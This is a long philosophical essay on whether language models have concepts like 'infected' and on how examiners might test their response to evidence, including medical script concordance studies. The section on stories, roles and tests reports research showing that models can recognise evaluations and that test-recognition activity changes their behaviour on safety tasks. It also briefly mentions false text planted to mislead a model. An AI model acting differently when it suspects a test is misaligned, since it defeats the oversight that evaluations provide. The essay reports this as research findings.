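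The user might supply the reference by intending the name to stand for whoever the text describes. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had happened to produce the same request. Readers might supply the reference instead. But if a frog evolved to croak something like "rain" on nights before rain, an English speaker could learn about the weather from the croak even though it wouldn't mean anything in English.

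The reference is easy to explain if GPT-4 intended to refer to Robespierre. Interpretationism allows GPT-4 to have such an intention, because on that view a system has beliefs and intentions if they explain its behaviour well enough. Suppose a model reads that Lu is a professor of French history and adds that Lu reads French and holds office hours. Nobody could predict these additions from the model's weights, but they are easy to predict if we assume the model believes that Lu is a professor of French history. Even if the model makes up that Lu teaches at Harvard, attributing that belief to it helps us predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. Lederman and Mahowald take the new names as some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions, but they also have some sympathy with the reply that the new names don't refer to anything.

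Even if we accept their case, it doesn't answer the octopus objection, because beliefs about how people write about professors would predict nearly the same answers as beliefs about Lu. Explaining behaviour well also wasn't enough to rule out the paranoid interpretation of the woman who bought a house in York.

### Being told things

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) think the debate starts in the wrong place. Their 2021 book used theories of reference to explain how an AI system's words could be about things. They now hold that we can simply observe ChatGPT telling us that Paris is the capital of France, and that a theory of reference has to fit this observation, just as it has to fit our own talk about Paris. If someone says that answering questions requires a further capacity, such as a concept of truth, Cappelen and Dever are inclined to conclude that ChatGPT has it.

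They also argue the point directly, for readers who find that too quick. On deflationary theories of truth, having the concept of truth takes little more than recognising that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, which ChatGPT can easily do. They think ChatGPT also aims at truth, because millions of people were trying to write true things when they produced its training text, and training kept the weights that matched that text. The Warsaw case counts against this, because pretraining rewards the model for matching what people write even when it is false.

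ChatGPT was given a puzzle meant to show that it responds to evidence. A bag held 1,000 marbles, of which 999 were large and red and one was small and blue. ChatGPT was 99.9% confident that a marble drawn at random was red. When told that the marble was small, it lowered that confidence to 0%, though it then called blue only "highly likely". A marble's size is evidence of its colour only if one remembers what was in the bag, so this is the kind of response the evidence standard requires. But it is only one easy puzzle, and similar puzzles are common in textbooks.

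Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT can encounter facts about marbles by being told them, even though it has encountered only sentences about marbles. Our own contact with marbles is also mediated, by our senses. They also don't think it matters that a text-only system can't go and look, since it can check one person's word against another's. They don't extend this account to training, because a model that doesn't yet understand English can't learn facts by being told them. They suggest that its evidence during training might instead be its own inclination to continue a text in a certain way. They compare this to the way a sentence can just strike a speaker as ungrammatical.

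A reader who knows about quarks only from books can think about them without having to detect one herself. Testimony is clearly enough in her case. But she has handled objects and seen them come apart, so she already knows what a part is when she reads that quarks are parts of protons. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who make the comparison with quarks, accept that a model's complete dependence on other people's words is a substantial difference.

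A user's message about a cut on her shin is evidence about the shin as well as about what she typed. A doctor on the telephone treats a caller's description as evidence about the shin, and so cares whether the caller is reliable. The examiner can check whether the assistant does the same by having the user add that she copied her message from a first-aid quiz and has no cut. The description hasn't changed, but it no longer supports any conclusion about her leg. The assistant should then withdraw its diagnosis if by "infected" it means infected, but it has no reason to if it means "fits the descriptions that people call infected".

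A defender of the octopus objection will say that people also retract claims in texts, so a good enough predictor of text would withdraw the diagnosis too. That is true, so no single case will show whether the assistant's beliefs are about wounds or only about texts. But descriptions of pus and fever so often occur together because infections cause both, and a thinker whose beliefs were only about texts would have no explanation of the pattern. Such a thinker resembles the house-buyer on the paranoid interpretation. If Robert Williams can reject that interpretation because it makes her beliefs unreasonable given her evidence, a similar argument might credit the assistant with beliefs about wounds.

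The argument also needs the premise that it would be unreasonable for the assistant to have no opinion about the world outside the text. The equivalent premise is plausible for the house-buyer, because she has seen houses and found them still standing when she came back. It is much less clear that text alone would make it unreasonable for the assistant to suspend judgement about whether there are any wounds.

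### Do the words mean anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, would reject an earlier step in the argument. They hold that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions. Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she sees the animal, but everyone else can tell it is a cricket bat. What she said is still false, and they think this is because she meant the animal. For her to have that intention, it is enough that her thought about the animal led her to speak, even if she had no conscious plan.

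They argue that language models lack even these modest intentions. The software that splits text into tokens does so regardless of meaning, giving "bat" the same code whether it refers to the animal or the piece of cricket equipment. Training rewards only the prediction of tokens, so if a model has any beliefs, they are about tokens.

The point about the code applies only to the model's input. Attention can then make the numbers for "bat" in a passage about caves differ from those in a passage about cricket. The point about training comes close to the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn against.

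Their reply to social externalists is stronger. Kripke, whose work helped found externalism, thought that a hearer borrows the reference of a name only if she intends to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she isn't talking about the emperor. So deference seems to require an intention, and those who say that a model defers must show that it has one or doesn't need one.

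Critics of Lederman and Mahowald imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights as one trained on ours. The critics conclude that models respond to statistics and not to intelligibility. But an externalist expects something like this in people too. If physicists had used "quark" for something else and written the same books, a reader who knows quarks only from books could have had exactly the same brain while thinking about that other thing. The imagined community shows that a model's weights don't settle what its words mean, but it doesn't follow that the words mean nothing.

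If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a nurse who reads the word "infected" in the assistant's output supplies its meaning herself, as though a competent speaker had written it. They call this "ersatz meaning" and accept that it can lead her to true beliefs. She could go on using the assistant much as before, though it would not have told her anything.

### Headaches and the colour red

People learn about quarks mostly from books, but they know about headaches from having them. Butlin noted that a chatbot's partial understanding of headaches would be the reverse of the usual kind, since it might know what textbooks say about their causes and treatment without ever having felt any pain. Some philosophers believe in *phenomenal concepts*, which only someone who has had the relevant experience can possess. If "headache" expresses one, a machine without experiences can't have the concept.

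The usual test case is Mary, a scientist imagined by the philosopher Frank Jackson in 1982, who knows every scientific fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Derek Ball argued in 2009 that Mary already has the concept "red", because she uses the word as other English speakers do. His opponents can reply that "red" expresses two concepts, and that Mary has only the one that doesn't require seeing red. But if Mary and someone outside the room both say that seeing red is an experience, the opponents must hold that the two have different thoughts, that the outsider has two concepts for which she would use "red", or that the outsider also lacks the concept that requires seeing red. Butlin finds none of these options attractive. He thinks that even if there are two concepts, Mary's is enough for her to understand that rashes are typically red. He also points to Helen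 Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy and became an author.

Much of our evidence about headaches is also available to a machine, because we learn about other people's headaches from what they say and do. If a boy complains of a headache on the morning of a test but goes out to play football when he hears that school is closed, we doubt him. If a pilot squints at the light and keeps rubbing her temples, we may suspect a headache even though she denies having one, since admitting it could keep her from flying. An assistant that used "headache" to mean "says their head hurts" would get both cases wrong. A machine can't have the evidence a person gets from her own headache, but failing to respond to evidence it never receives doesn't count against it, just as being unable to see redness doesn't count against a blind doctor.

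"Red" is similar up to a point. Text can teach a system that a white sheet under a red lamp looks red but isn't. It also carries some of the pattern of similarities between colours. Iwan Williams describes a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, who compared the activations that colour words produced in three language models with a standard map of how people perceive colours. The two arrangements matched to a modest but statistically significant degree. Williams notes that the models may have learned only how people use colour words, since that usage follows the same pattern. Explaining "red" in terms of "looks red" doesn't solve the problem, because a text-only system has never seen anything look red either. It depends on deference much more for "red" than for "infected".

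### Does deference replace the standard?

On some versions of externalism, text alone would be enough. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen's view that a word has its usual meaning if its user picked it up by interacting with a community that uses it that way, regardless of how the user responds to evidence. That may be a good account of what a word refers to, but it is too weak as an account of who has the concept, because a photocopied "Shakespeare" refers to the poet even though the photocopier has no concept of him.

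Butlin asks for more than this. His chatbot must be disposed to change how it uses a word when it learns that experts use it differently, which is itself a response to evidence. Such deference lowers the evidence standard without replacing it, since the assistant can know rather little about headaches if it responds sensibly to people who know more. It must also be selective. If it calls a wound infected whenever a user insists, it is again using "infected" to mean "has been called infected". It should give more weight to a surgeon than to a neighbour, but less to the surgeon if she is looking at the wrong patient's notes.

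Correction can also help show which concept an assistant is using when two fit its answers equally well. Suppose it has called several healing ulcers infected because swabs grew bacteria, and a doctor explains that bacteria on an ulcer don't make it infected. If the assistant was trying to use the word as doctors do, it should withdraw its earlier diagnoses as mistaken. If by "infected" it meant "has bacteria growing in it", those diagnoses were true, and the doctor has only told it that she uses the word differently. But unless the system stores what the doctor said, the correction won't carry over to the next user's conversation.

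## How context changes what counts as evidence

Once a doctor has explained that bacteria on an ulcer don't make it infected, the medical assistant should draw a weaker conclusion from the next swab that grows bacteria, even if the lab report is worded the same as before. What evidence supports always depends on background information, which is whatever the thinker already accepts. The examiner can't judge whether an answer was reasonable until she knows what the assistant took for granted.

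### A black crow against "all crows are black"

It seems obvious that finding a black crow supports the claim that all crows are black, if only slightly. The statistician I. J. Good showed in *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring* (1967) that it can do the opposite. Suppose we know that we live in one of two worlds. The first has 100 black crows, no crows of any other colour and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. Someone picks a bird at random from all the birds in our world, and it turns out to be a black crow. (Most later discussions use ravens.)

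The chance of picking a black crow is about 1 in 10,000 in the first world and about 1 in 1,000 in the second. The black crow therefore favours the second world, where not all crows are black, by about ten to one. If the two worlds seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that all crows are black falls from 0.5 to about 0.09.

Good separates the evidence into two parts. Picking a crow strongly favours the second world, because crows are ten times as common there. Learning that the crow is black favours the first world, but only by 1,001 to 1,000. If the person had picked only from the crows, the same black crow would have supported "all crows are black". So a reasonable response depends on how the person chose the bird, which nobody could learn by looking at the bird.

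The philosopher Carl Hempel replied in *The White Shoe* (1967) that Good had changed the subject. Hempel had claimed that "this is a crow and it is black" supports the hypothesis when we have no other information, whereas Good had added a great deal about the two worlds. That may save Hempel's principle, but it doesn't help an examiner, because any thinker she tests will have more than one sentence to go on. If she doesn't say how the bird was chosen, the assistant will rely on its own assumptions.

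### White cells and missing pus

The white-cell count is a medical example, though a less clear-cut one. White blood cells fight infection, and for years doctors treated an unusually low or high count as a sign of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Evaluation of leukopenia during sepsis as a marker of sepsis-defining organ dysfunction* (Belok, Bosch and colleagues, 2021) studied 5,909 intensive-care patients with suspected infections, excluding people with cancer and other conditions that can keep the count low. Of the patients with a low count, 27.2% died in hospital, compared with 15.0% of those with a normal count. The study links a low count to a worse outcome, but because doctors already suspected infection in every patient, it doesn't measure how well a low count indicates infection.

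Chemotherapy lowers the white cell count whether or not the patient has an infection. Penack, Becker and colleagues (2014), in *Management of sepsis in neutropenic patients*, therefore advise doctors not to use the count as a criterion for sepsis in patients with neutropenia, a shortage of the white cells called neutrophils. But neutropenia also leaves patients with less protection against microbes, and an update of the same German guideline by Kochanek, Schalk and colleagues (2019) lists it as an independent risk factor for infection. A low count in a patient on chemotherapy is therefore still a reason to expect infection, even though it can't be treated as a symptom of one. An AI assistant that had learned only to ignore low counts in cancer patients would miss this risk.

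*Clinical presentation of infection in granulocytopenic patients* (1975) examined 344 infections in people with cancer. Patients with very few neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, had less discharge, swelling and local heat than other patients, but nearly all still had redness and pain. Pus consists largely of dead neutrophils, so a patient with hardly any may not produce it.

This affects what the assistant should conclude when a user says that there is no pus. Suppose pus appears in 60% of infected cuts and 10% of clean ones. If one cut in five is infected, learning that there is no pus lowers the probability of infection from 0.20 to 0.10. Now suppose that among patients on chemotherapy it appears in only 10% of infected cuts and 2% of clean ones. The same news lowers the probability only to about 0.19. (These numbers are invented, and the example ignores the higher risk of infection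 during chemotherapy.)

Doctors disagree about how common fever is in patients with very few white cells. The 1975 study found that it was much more common in these patients, while *Prognostic accuracy of SOFA, qSOFA and SIRS criteria in hematological cancer patients* warns that patients with neutropenia often have neither fever nor pus. Another guideline, *Diagnosis and empirical treatment of fever of unknown origin (FUO)*, tells doctors to treat fever in neutropenia as a sign of infection unless something else, such as a drug reaction or a transfusion, definitely explains it. It adds that prednisone and some painkillers can hide a fever. The examiner shouldn't mark an assistant down for holding either view, but she can expect it to ask which drugs the patient has been taking.

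### Two kinds of defeater

The drug reaction and the painkillers are both defeaters, since they weaken the support that a temperature reading would otherwise give. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock distinguishes two kinds. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An *undercutting defeater* is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, but not a reason to think the conclusion is false. In Pollock's example of undercutting, Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white. Simon, who is reliable, then says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark removes the reason that Herbert gave, but it is no reason to think that all swans are white, because Herbert could be right by accident.

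For the user with the cut shin, a clean tissue sample is a rebutting defeater, and an allergy that explains the redness is an undercutting one. An examiner can test whether the assistant distinguishes the two by having a user with a cut but no redness mention that she is allergic to her dressing. There is no redness for the allergy to explain, so the assistant's confidence that the cut is infected should not change. If its confidence falls, it has probably learned to associate "allergy" with "not infected" and is treating an undercutting defeater as a rebutting one.

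Defeaters can be defeated as well. If the user adds that the dressing never touched the red part of her shin, the allergy no longer explains the redness, and the assistant should become more confident of infection again. Sometimes two reasons defeat each other. Pollock imagines sitting in a windowless room when one reliable person comes in and says it is raining, and another says it isn't. He thinks that, with nothing else to go on, we should have no opinion about the weather. Likewise, a reasonable assistant given contradictory reports from two equally good laboratories would say that it couldn't tell.

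### If anything can bear on anything

The importance of background information also leads to an objection to the evidence standard. W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that experience never tests a statement alone. When a prediction fails, we can give up the hypothesis or some other assumption, such as that the instrument or the witness was reliable. We can hold on to any statement if we change enough of our other beliefs. Jerry Fodor, whose causal theory was one of the tracking theories, added in 1983 that a fact from any field may bear on a hypothesis in any other. Botany can be relevant to astronomy if someone finds the connection. This view is called *holism* about evidence.

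If holism is right, how a doctor responds to a finding depends on everything else she believes. One doctor becomes more worried about infection when she sees pus, while another doesn't because she thinks the patient is an actor wearing make-up. Both have the concept of infection. It seems that any response could be compatible with having the concept, given suitable beliefs. If so, no particular response is necessary for having it, and Fodor concluded that having a concept doesn't consist in responding to evidence.

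Some philosophers answer that each concept has a few *canonical grounds*, which anyone with the concept must treat as reasons for applying it. Peacocke's condition for "red" was of this kind, and Pollock proposed that something's looking red is a defeasible reason to believe it is red. Canonical grounds can be defeated, as when a white sheet looks red under a red lamp, but someone who never treated looking red as a reason to call something red would lack the concept. This is convincing for "red" and for words like "and", but less so for "infected". Nearly every patient in the 1975 study had redness and pain, but a child who knows only that infected cuts need a doctor may not associate either with infection.

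We can instead require *conditional sensitivities*. The concept of infection then only requires people to become more worried on seeing pus if they believe that infections cause pus and that this pus is real. The doctor who suspects make-up meets this requirement, because she would change her mind if the pus didn't wash off. Good's crow example shows that such requirements can be strict. Someone who knows the numbers in both worlds and how the bird was chosen ought to lose confidence that all crows are black, and she can't appeal to holism to avoid this unless she doubts one of those facts.

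Fodor could object that nobody can finish writing the conditions, because there is always another fact to doubt. This matters less if we interpret beliefs and concepts together, as Lewis and Robert Williams do. The examiner can explain a strange answer by supposing that the assistant has a strange belief, but can then use that belief to predict other answers. If the assistant dismisses pus because it thinks the user is an actor, it shouldn't go on to recommend antibiotics. Each extra belief has to fit the assistant's other answers, and should be one the assistant could reasonably have formed from what it has read. An interpretation that needs a new and unlikely belief for every answer is bad, even though no single answer refutes it.

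So holism rules out tests that require one fixed response to a finding, but it doesn't show that concepts are independent of evidence. It also supports Fodor's own theory less than it might seem to. A doctor's thought "infected" is connected to actual infections only because of what she believes about pus, laboratories and colleagues. Fodor answered that it doesn't matter which beliefs maintain the connection, as long as the connection exists. That avoids having to say which responses are reasonable, but it leaves open the earlier question of whether the thought is connected to infection or to its signs.

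### What a language model has to go on

To test an assistant on this basis, the examiner needs to know its background information. Lewis distinguished the probabilities a thinker starts with from the evidence she receives. In a language model, the weights seem to provide the starting probabilities and the context window the evidence. The match is rough because the weights contain habits of style and reasoning as well as facts, and because the model usually can't tell where it learned something. It therefore usually can't discount a claim because of its source, as a doctor can when she remembers that the claim came from a forty-year-old textbook.

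The context window contains the instructions and the conversation, and it may also contain documents retrieved by a search. The operator may have written "all patients using this service are on chemotherapy", which is background information for every message that follows. A retrieved document is testimony from a source that may be old, mistaken or about someone else. A reasonable reader would weigh these differently, though the model receives them all as tokens.

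Researchers who study conflicts between the prompt and a model's stored knowledge need a way to find out what that knowledge is. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of computer code, defines it as the model's response to a question with no other context. Like Hempel's crow, this response is meant to be evidence by itself. But even without other context, the response can depend greatly on how the question is worded.

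Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The models had up to 32 billion parameters, well short of today's strongest systems. The researchers used 47,299 such prompts about 218 countries, plus smaller sets about athletes, authors, companies and languages, and recorded whether each model gave the answer in the prompt or the one it had memorised. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer. Training after the text-prediction stage had no consistent effect. It made Ministral's Instruct models about 21 percentage points more likely to give the memorised answer, but Qwen3 models about 13 points less likely.

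Changing only the wording of the question could shift a model's use of memorised answers by up to 95 points (the paper's abstract gives 80). The largest shift came from replacing the question with a sentence for the model to finish, beginning "Of course, the capital of…". Some of this may be reasonable, since "of course" suggests that the writer is stating something well known. Putting an unrelated passage about plant cells between the question and a false statement, such as that London is the capital of Poland, also changed the answers, which is not reasonable because the passage has no bearing on the question. In one Pythia model, about 128 tokens of it raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 29% to 93%. In some Qwen3 and Ministral models, the passage lowered that share.

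It is harder to say what a reasonable answer would have been. The user may be mistaken, joking or asking the model to suppose that London is the capital. Fouilhé and colleagues point out that we only sometimes want a model to prefer the prompt to what it learned in training. Argentina's footballers were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained before then needs to accept a user's correction that Spain are now champions. It should not accept a false statement planted in a document to mislead it. Pollock thinks people presume that what was true earlier is still true unless they have a reason to doubt it. That presumption is much safer for capitals than for world champions because capitals change less often.

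*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tries to explain why earlier experiments gave such different results. When a 2021 experiment swapped a name in a passage, models kept to their stored answer 47% of the time. When a 2024 experiment used fluent passages written to contradict what the models had stored, they followed the passage 96% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. A detailed passage does usually deserve more trust than a bare assertion, so some of this sensitivity counts in the models' favor, but it is easy to write a fluent passage that is false. The paper also reports that when prompts contained plausible but conflicting information, the accuracy of GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, fell from 89.2% to 33.7% on questions it should have answered from stored knowledge.

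Besides conflicts between prompt and memory, a survey cited in *MillStone* (2025) lists conflicts between different parts of a prompt and conflicts within what a model has stored. For example, a model may have learned two capitals for the same country from texts of different dates. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) measures conflicts within stored information by how much the meaning of a model's answers varies, and predicts more variation for facts that change or that people dispute. If the assistant's stored information about an antibiotic is inconsistent, there may be no single belief for the examiner to treat as the assistant's background.

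Under the evidence standard, these experiments point to a problem with method more than to a lack of concepts in the models. A model that answers "London" may still know what a capital is. When Fouilhé and colleagues tested the models without conflicting prompts, some of the smaller ones, GPT-2 and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, could not name a single author correctly in the set of questions about books, so accepting the author named in a prompt didn't require them to give up anything they knew.

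### Stories, roles and tests

A prompt can also change what the same words are evidence of. Suppose a novelist asks the assistant to continue a fantasy in which a healing spell turns the skin around a wound red. The hero's shin is red and hot. In the story, this is a sign of healing, and an assistant that warned him about infection would have misread the evidence. If the novelist then writes that her own shin is red and hot, the assistant should treat this as a possible sign of infection. Someone who has the concept of infection can handle both cases because they know which background information applies to the story and which applies to the novelist's leg.

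Similarly, if a teacher asks the assistant to role-play a physician of the year 1500, it may blame a festering wound on corrupted humours instead of microbes. This doesn't show that it believes in humours. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, use the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on for some purpose. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while what someone accepts can vary with what is at stake. They recommend changing the context, the evidence and the stakes to tell the two apart. For example, the teacher could say that a pupil has just cut himself and ask what to do. If the assistant still recommends balancing his humours, the role no longer explains its answer.

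This comparison doesn't always give a clear answer, as its proponents acknowledge. Some philosophers think that human beliefs are fragmented, so that different contexts bring out different beliefs. An assistant that gives good advice about infection in a clinic and bad advice about it in a chat about gardening might be accepting claims for the sake of conversation, or its beliefs about infection might be fragmented.

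Signs that a message comes from an examiner also matter. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 language models could distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 transcripts of ordinary use, asking each model several questions about every transcript. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen ordinary transcript, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. Each company's newest tested model scored higher than its older ones, and newer models have come out since.

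These scores measure what a model can do when asked directly. They don't measure how often it considers the possibility of a test unprompted, or whether it then behaves differently. Li and colleagues review some evidence on both points. Anthropic reported that mentions of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Several teams have found that strengthening or suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test changes how a model behaves on safety tasks.

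An assistant that recognises it is being tested has extra evidence. People who write exam questions rarely include a detail for no reason, so "she is allergic to the dressing" is a hint that the answer isn't infection. The assistant could withdraw its diagnosis because of the hint, without connecting the allergy with the redness. The examiner can guard against this by adding details that look like hints but have no bearing on the wound, such as a peanut allergy. Another safeguard is to use messages from real patients, with their permission, because these contain many details that nobody included for a purpose.

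### What a wrong answer leaves open

Suppose a user on chemotherapy writes that the skin around a small cut is sore and slightly red, but that there is no pus. The assistant tells her that the cut probably isn't infected and that she can wait a few days. A careful doctor would want to see her at once. The assistant's answer has at least five possible explanations:

- It has no concept of infection, and has merely learned that reassuring replies often follow the words "no pus".
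- It has another concept, such as "looks inflamed", and the cut hardly looks inflamed.
- It has the concept but different background information. For example, it may not know that people with very few white cells produce little pus.
- It has understood the situation differently. It may have taken the message for a quiz question about ordinary cuts, or for a line from a story.
- It has made a slip. The software picks each token partly at random, and an unlucky early word such as "fortunately" may have committed the rest of the reply to good news.

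The last explanation doesn't involve reasons, so the examiner shouldn't look for a belief that would make the answer sensible. Anthropologists face a similar choice when people in another culture do something that seems irrational. Browning and Theunissen (2026) argue in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* that methods from the social sciences can help decide when to call a language model's behaviour irrational and when to explain it in non-rational terms.

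### Varying evidence and background separately

An examiner can't decide between these explanations from one answer. In a *crossed design*, she combines every version of the evidence with every version of the background to see what each contributes. Li and colleagues used one to find out why some transcripts seemed more like tests than others. They had six models each produce transcripts of ordinary use and had all six judge every model's transcripts, which gave 36 combinations. Every judge rated the transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as most like ordinary use, so the result came from the transcripts rather than from one judge's preference. If each model had judged only its own transcripts, the researchers could not have known whether a difference came from the transcripts or the judge.

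To test the assistant, the examiner could vary a laboratory's printed result and what the assistant knows about the laboratory. Suppose the wound has an even chance of being infected, the user has already described the skin in full, and a result from a good laboratory has a likelihood ratio of 20 if positive and 0.05 if negative. The table shows the reasonable response for three concepts.

| The laboratory | Printed result | "Infected" | "Looks inflamed" | "Has been called infected" |
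|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works normally | Infected | 0.95 | No change | Becomes certain |
| Works normally | Not infected | 0.05 | No change | No change |
| Mixed up the samples at random | Infected | 0.50 | No change | Becomes certain |
| Mixed up the samples at random | Not infected | 0.50 | No change | No change |
| Printed every result the wrong way round | Infected | 0.05 | No change | Becomes certain |
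| Printed every result the wrong way round | Not infected | 0.95 | No change | No change |

The last two rows contain a reversal like the one with the crows. They also show whether an assistant becomes less confident whenever someone criticises a laboratory. Such an assistant would do well when the samples were mixed up, but its confidence would fall to 0.50 when the results were the wrong way round.

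The examiner has to look at the results for each laboratory separately. If she averaged over the three laboratories, "infected" would give 0.50 after either a positive or a negative result, and the printed result would seem to make no difference. "Looks inflamed" predicts the same averages, so the averages could not distinguish the two.

In a crossed design, answers that follow another concept's column show that the system is using that concept. To tell slips from misunderstandings, the examiner can run each combination many times, in fresh conversations and with different wording. Slips should be scattered across the table, while a misunderstanding should keep producing the same wrong answer.

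She can test for missing background information by supplying it. In the chemotherapy case, she could add a statement to half of the messages that people with very few white cells produce little pus. If the assistant then recommends seeing a doctor at once, it probably had the concept but lacked that fact. But adding anything to a prompt can change a model's answer, as the passage about plant cells did, so the other half should contain an irrelevant statement of the same length, such as one about the hospital's car park.

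She could test whether the assistant misread the situation by presenting each combination of the two printed results and three laboratories as a patient's message, a scene in a novel and an exam question, which makes 18 versions. If the pattern in the "infected" column appears in the patient versions but not in the exam versions, the assistant's reading of the situation probably caused it. But this works only if the assistant believes what she tells it. If it recognises all 18 versions as tests, it is in the same situation every time, however she presents them.

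Like the examiner's earlier tests, the design can't distinguish between concepts that produce the same answers for every combination. It also can't distinguish a system that has no concept from one that has a concept she hasn't thought of, because in both cases the answers fit none of her columns.

It also controls only what the assistant has read, not what it accepts. Suppose the assistant's confidence goes to 0.50 when the user says the results were reversed. It may have ignored the direction of the error, or it may have understood the correction and thought the user was as likely to be wrong as right. The examiner could ask how likely it thinks the error is and compare the answer with its diagnosis, but she would then be relying on what the assistant means by "error" and "likely" to work out what it means by "infected".

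## Testing language models by their answers

Medical schools have for decades set a test similar to the imaginary examiner's. In a *script concordance test*, a student reads a short clinical story and a hypothesis about it, such as a diagnosis. She then learns one new fact and rates how it changes the likelihood of the hypothesis, from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely). She does not have to diagnose the patient, and she could get full marks even if the hypothesis was false. Of the tests in use, this one therefore comes closest to the evidence standard.

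The student's mark depends on a panel of experienced doctors who have answered the same questions. In the usual method, the panel's most popular answer earns one point, and any other answer earns a fraction that depends on how many panel members chose it. Suppose ten doctors consider whether spreading redness makes infection more likely. Six answer +1, three answer +2 and one answers 0. The student would get one point for +1, half a point for +2 or a sixth of a point for 0. A score of 68% therefore doesn't mean that she was right 68% of the time.

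People do better on these tests as they gain experience. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) reports results for 155 people tested on cancer radiotherapy. Medical students averaged about 52, residents (doctors in specialist training) 71 and specialists 77. So the test measures something that doctors learn in practice. These scores don't show whether agreeing with the panel means using the information well, and *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes that link as an inference.

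### Ten models and 750 questions

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues gave 750 of these questions to ten language models and published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The questions came from ten sets, nine of them previously unreleased. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending (fully qualified) physicians.

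PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* lists scores for five of the models. OpenAI's o3 came first with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9%, o1-preview with 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 with 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview with 52.1%. Models matched or beat the students on several of the sets but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. They usually score much higher on multiple-choice medical exams.

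Under the evidence standard, the kinds of mistakes models make matter more than their scores. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, report that the models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely. *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, an interview with McCoy in the student newspaper The Gateway, adds that the new fact was irrelevant in 30% of the questions. Doctors recognised these facts as irrelevant and ignored them, while the models treated them as significant about 90% of the time.

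The models' answers about irrelevant facts are good evidence that they were poor at telling relevant findings from irrelevant ones. A habit in using the scale might explain the extreme answers, since a model that correctly classed a fact as supporting the diagnosis could choose +2 to mean "yes, definitely more likely". But irrelevant facts call for a 0 however one uses the rest of the scale. Perhaps the models treated every fact as relevant because it appeared in an exam question, though the doctors could have done the same, and 0 was always one of the options.

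The models' overreaction to findings is weaker evidence about which concepts they had. A model that used "infected" to mean "looks inflamed" would go wrong on particular findings, such as a scan of a deep infection under normal skin. Overreacting to every finding doesn't favour that rival concept or any other. To find out what a model means by "infected", a researcher would need its answers to individual questions about infection, but the published scores combine many specialties and include both diagnoses and treatment decisions.

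The overall score can also reward a system that ignores the evidence. A program that always answered 0 would get full marks wherever 0 was the panel's most common answer, which should include most of the irrelevant facts. It would also get fractions of a point elsewhere.

The effect of training models to reason step by step is less clear than some reports suggest. The University of Alberta's press release *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) attributes worse overconfidence to some improvements meant to help models reason. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier version of the study with only four models, found that o1-preview, which has this training, did worse than GPT-4o, which doesn't. In the final study, three other models with this training had mixed results: o3 came first, but DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came behind GPT-4o. The training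 doesn't predict the overall score, though it may still make extreme answers more common.

Newer models have replaced all five, so the results describe systems from 2025. Repeating the test on current models with the same questions would give results that are harder to interpret, because McCoy's team has since published the questions and newer models' training data may include them.

### Cases that unfold

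The assistant usually gets its evidence gradually, as a user answers its questions. ER-Reason, a set of tests that Jiang and colleagues describe, measures response to evidence that arrives this way. It has 787 script concordance questions, based on 194 emergency cases, which check whether a model's beliefs move in the right direction and by the right amount as findings accumulate. Physicians supplied 2,555 judgements for comparison, just over three per question on average, which is too few to show much about how far doctors disagree on any one question.

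*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models in a simulated oral exam, where they had to ask for information about the patient. Models whose confidence changed more as information arrived, in either direction, tended to improve their diagnoses more. This seems to conflict with McCoy's finding that models change their minds too much, but both can be true if most of what a model asks for in an oral exam is relevant. The size of a change doesn't show whether it was reasonable, because an assistant could also become much more worried about infection on hearing the user's shoe size.

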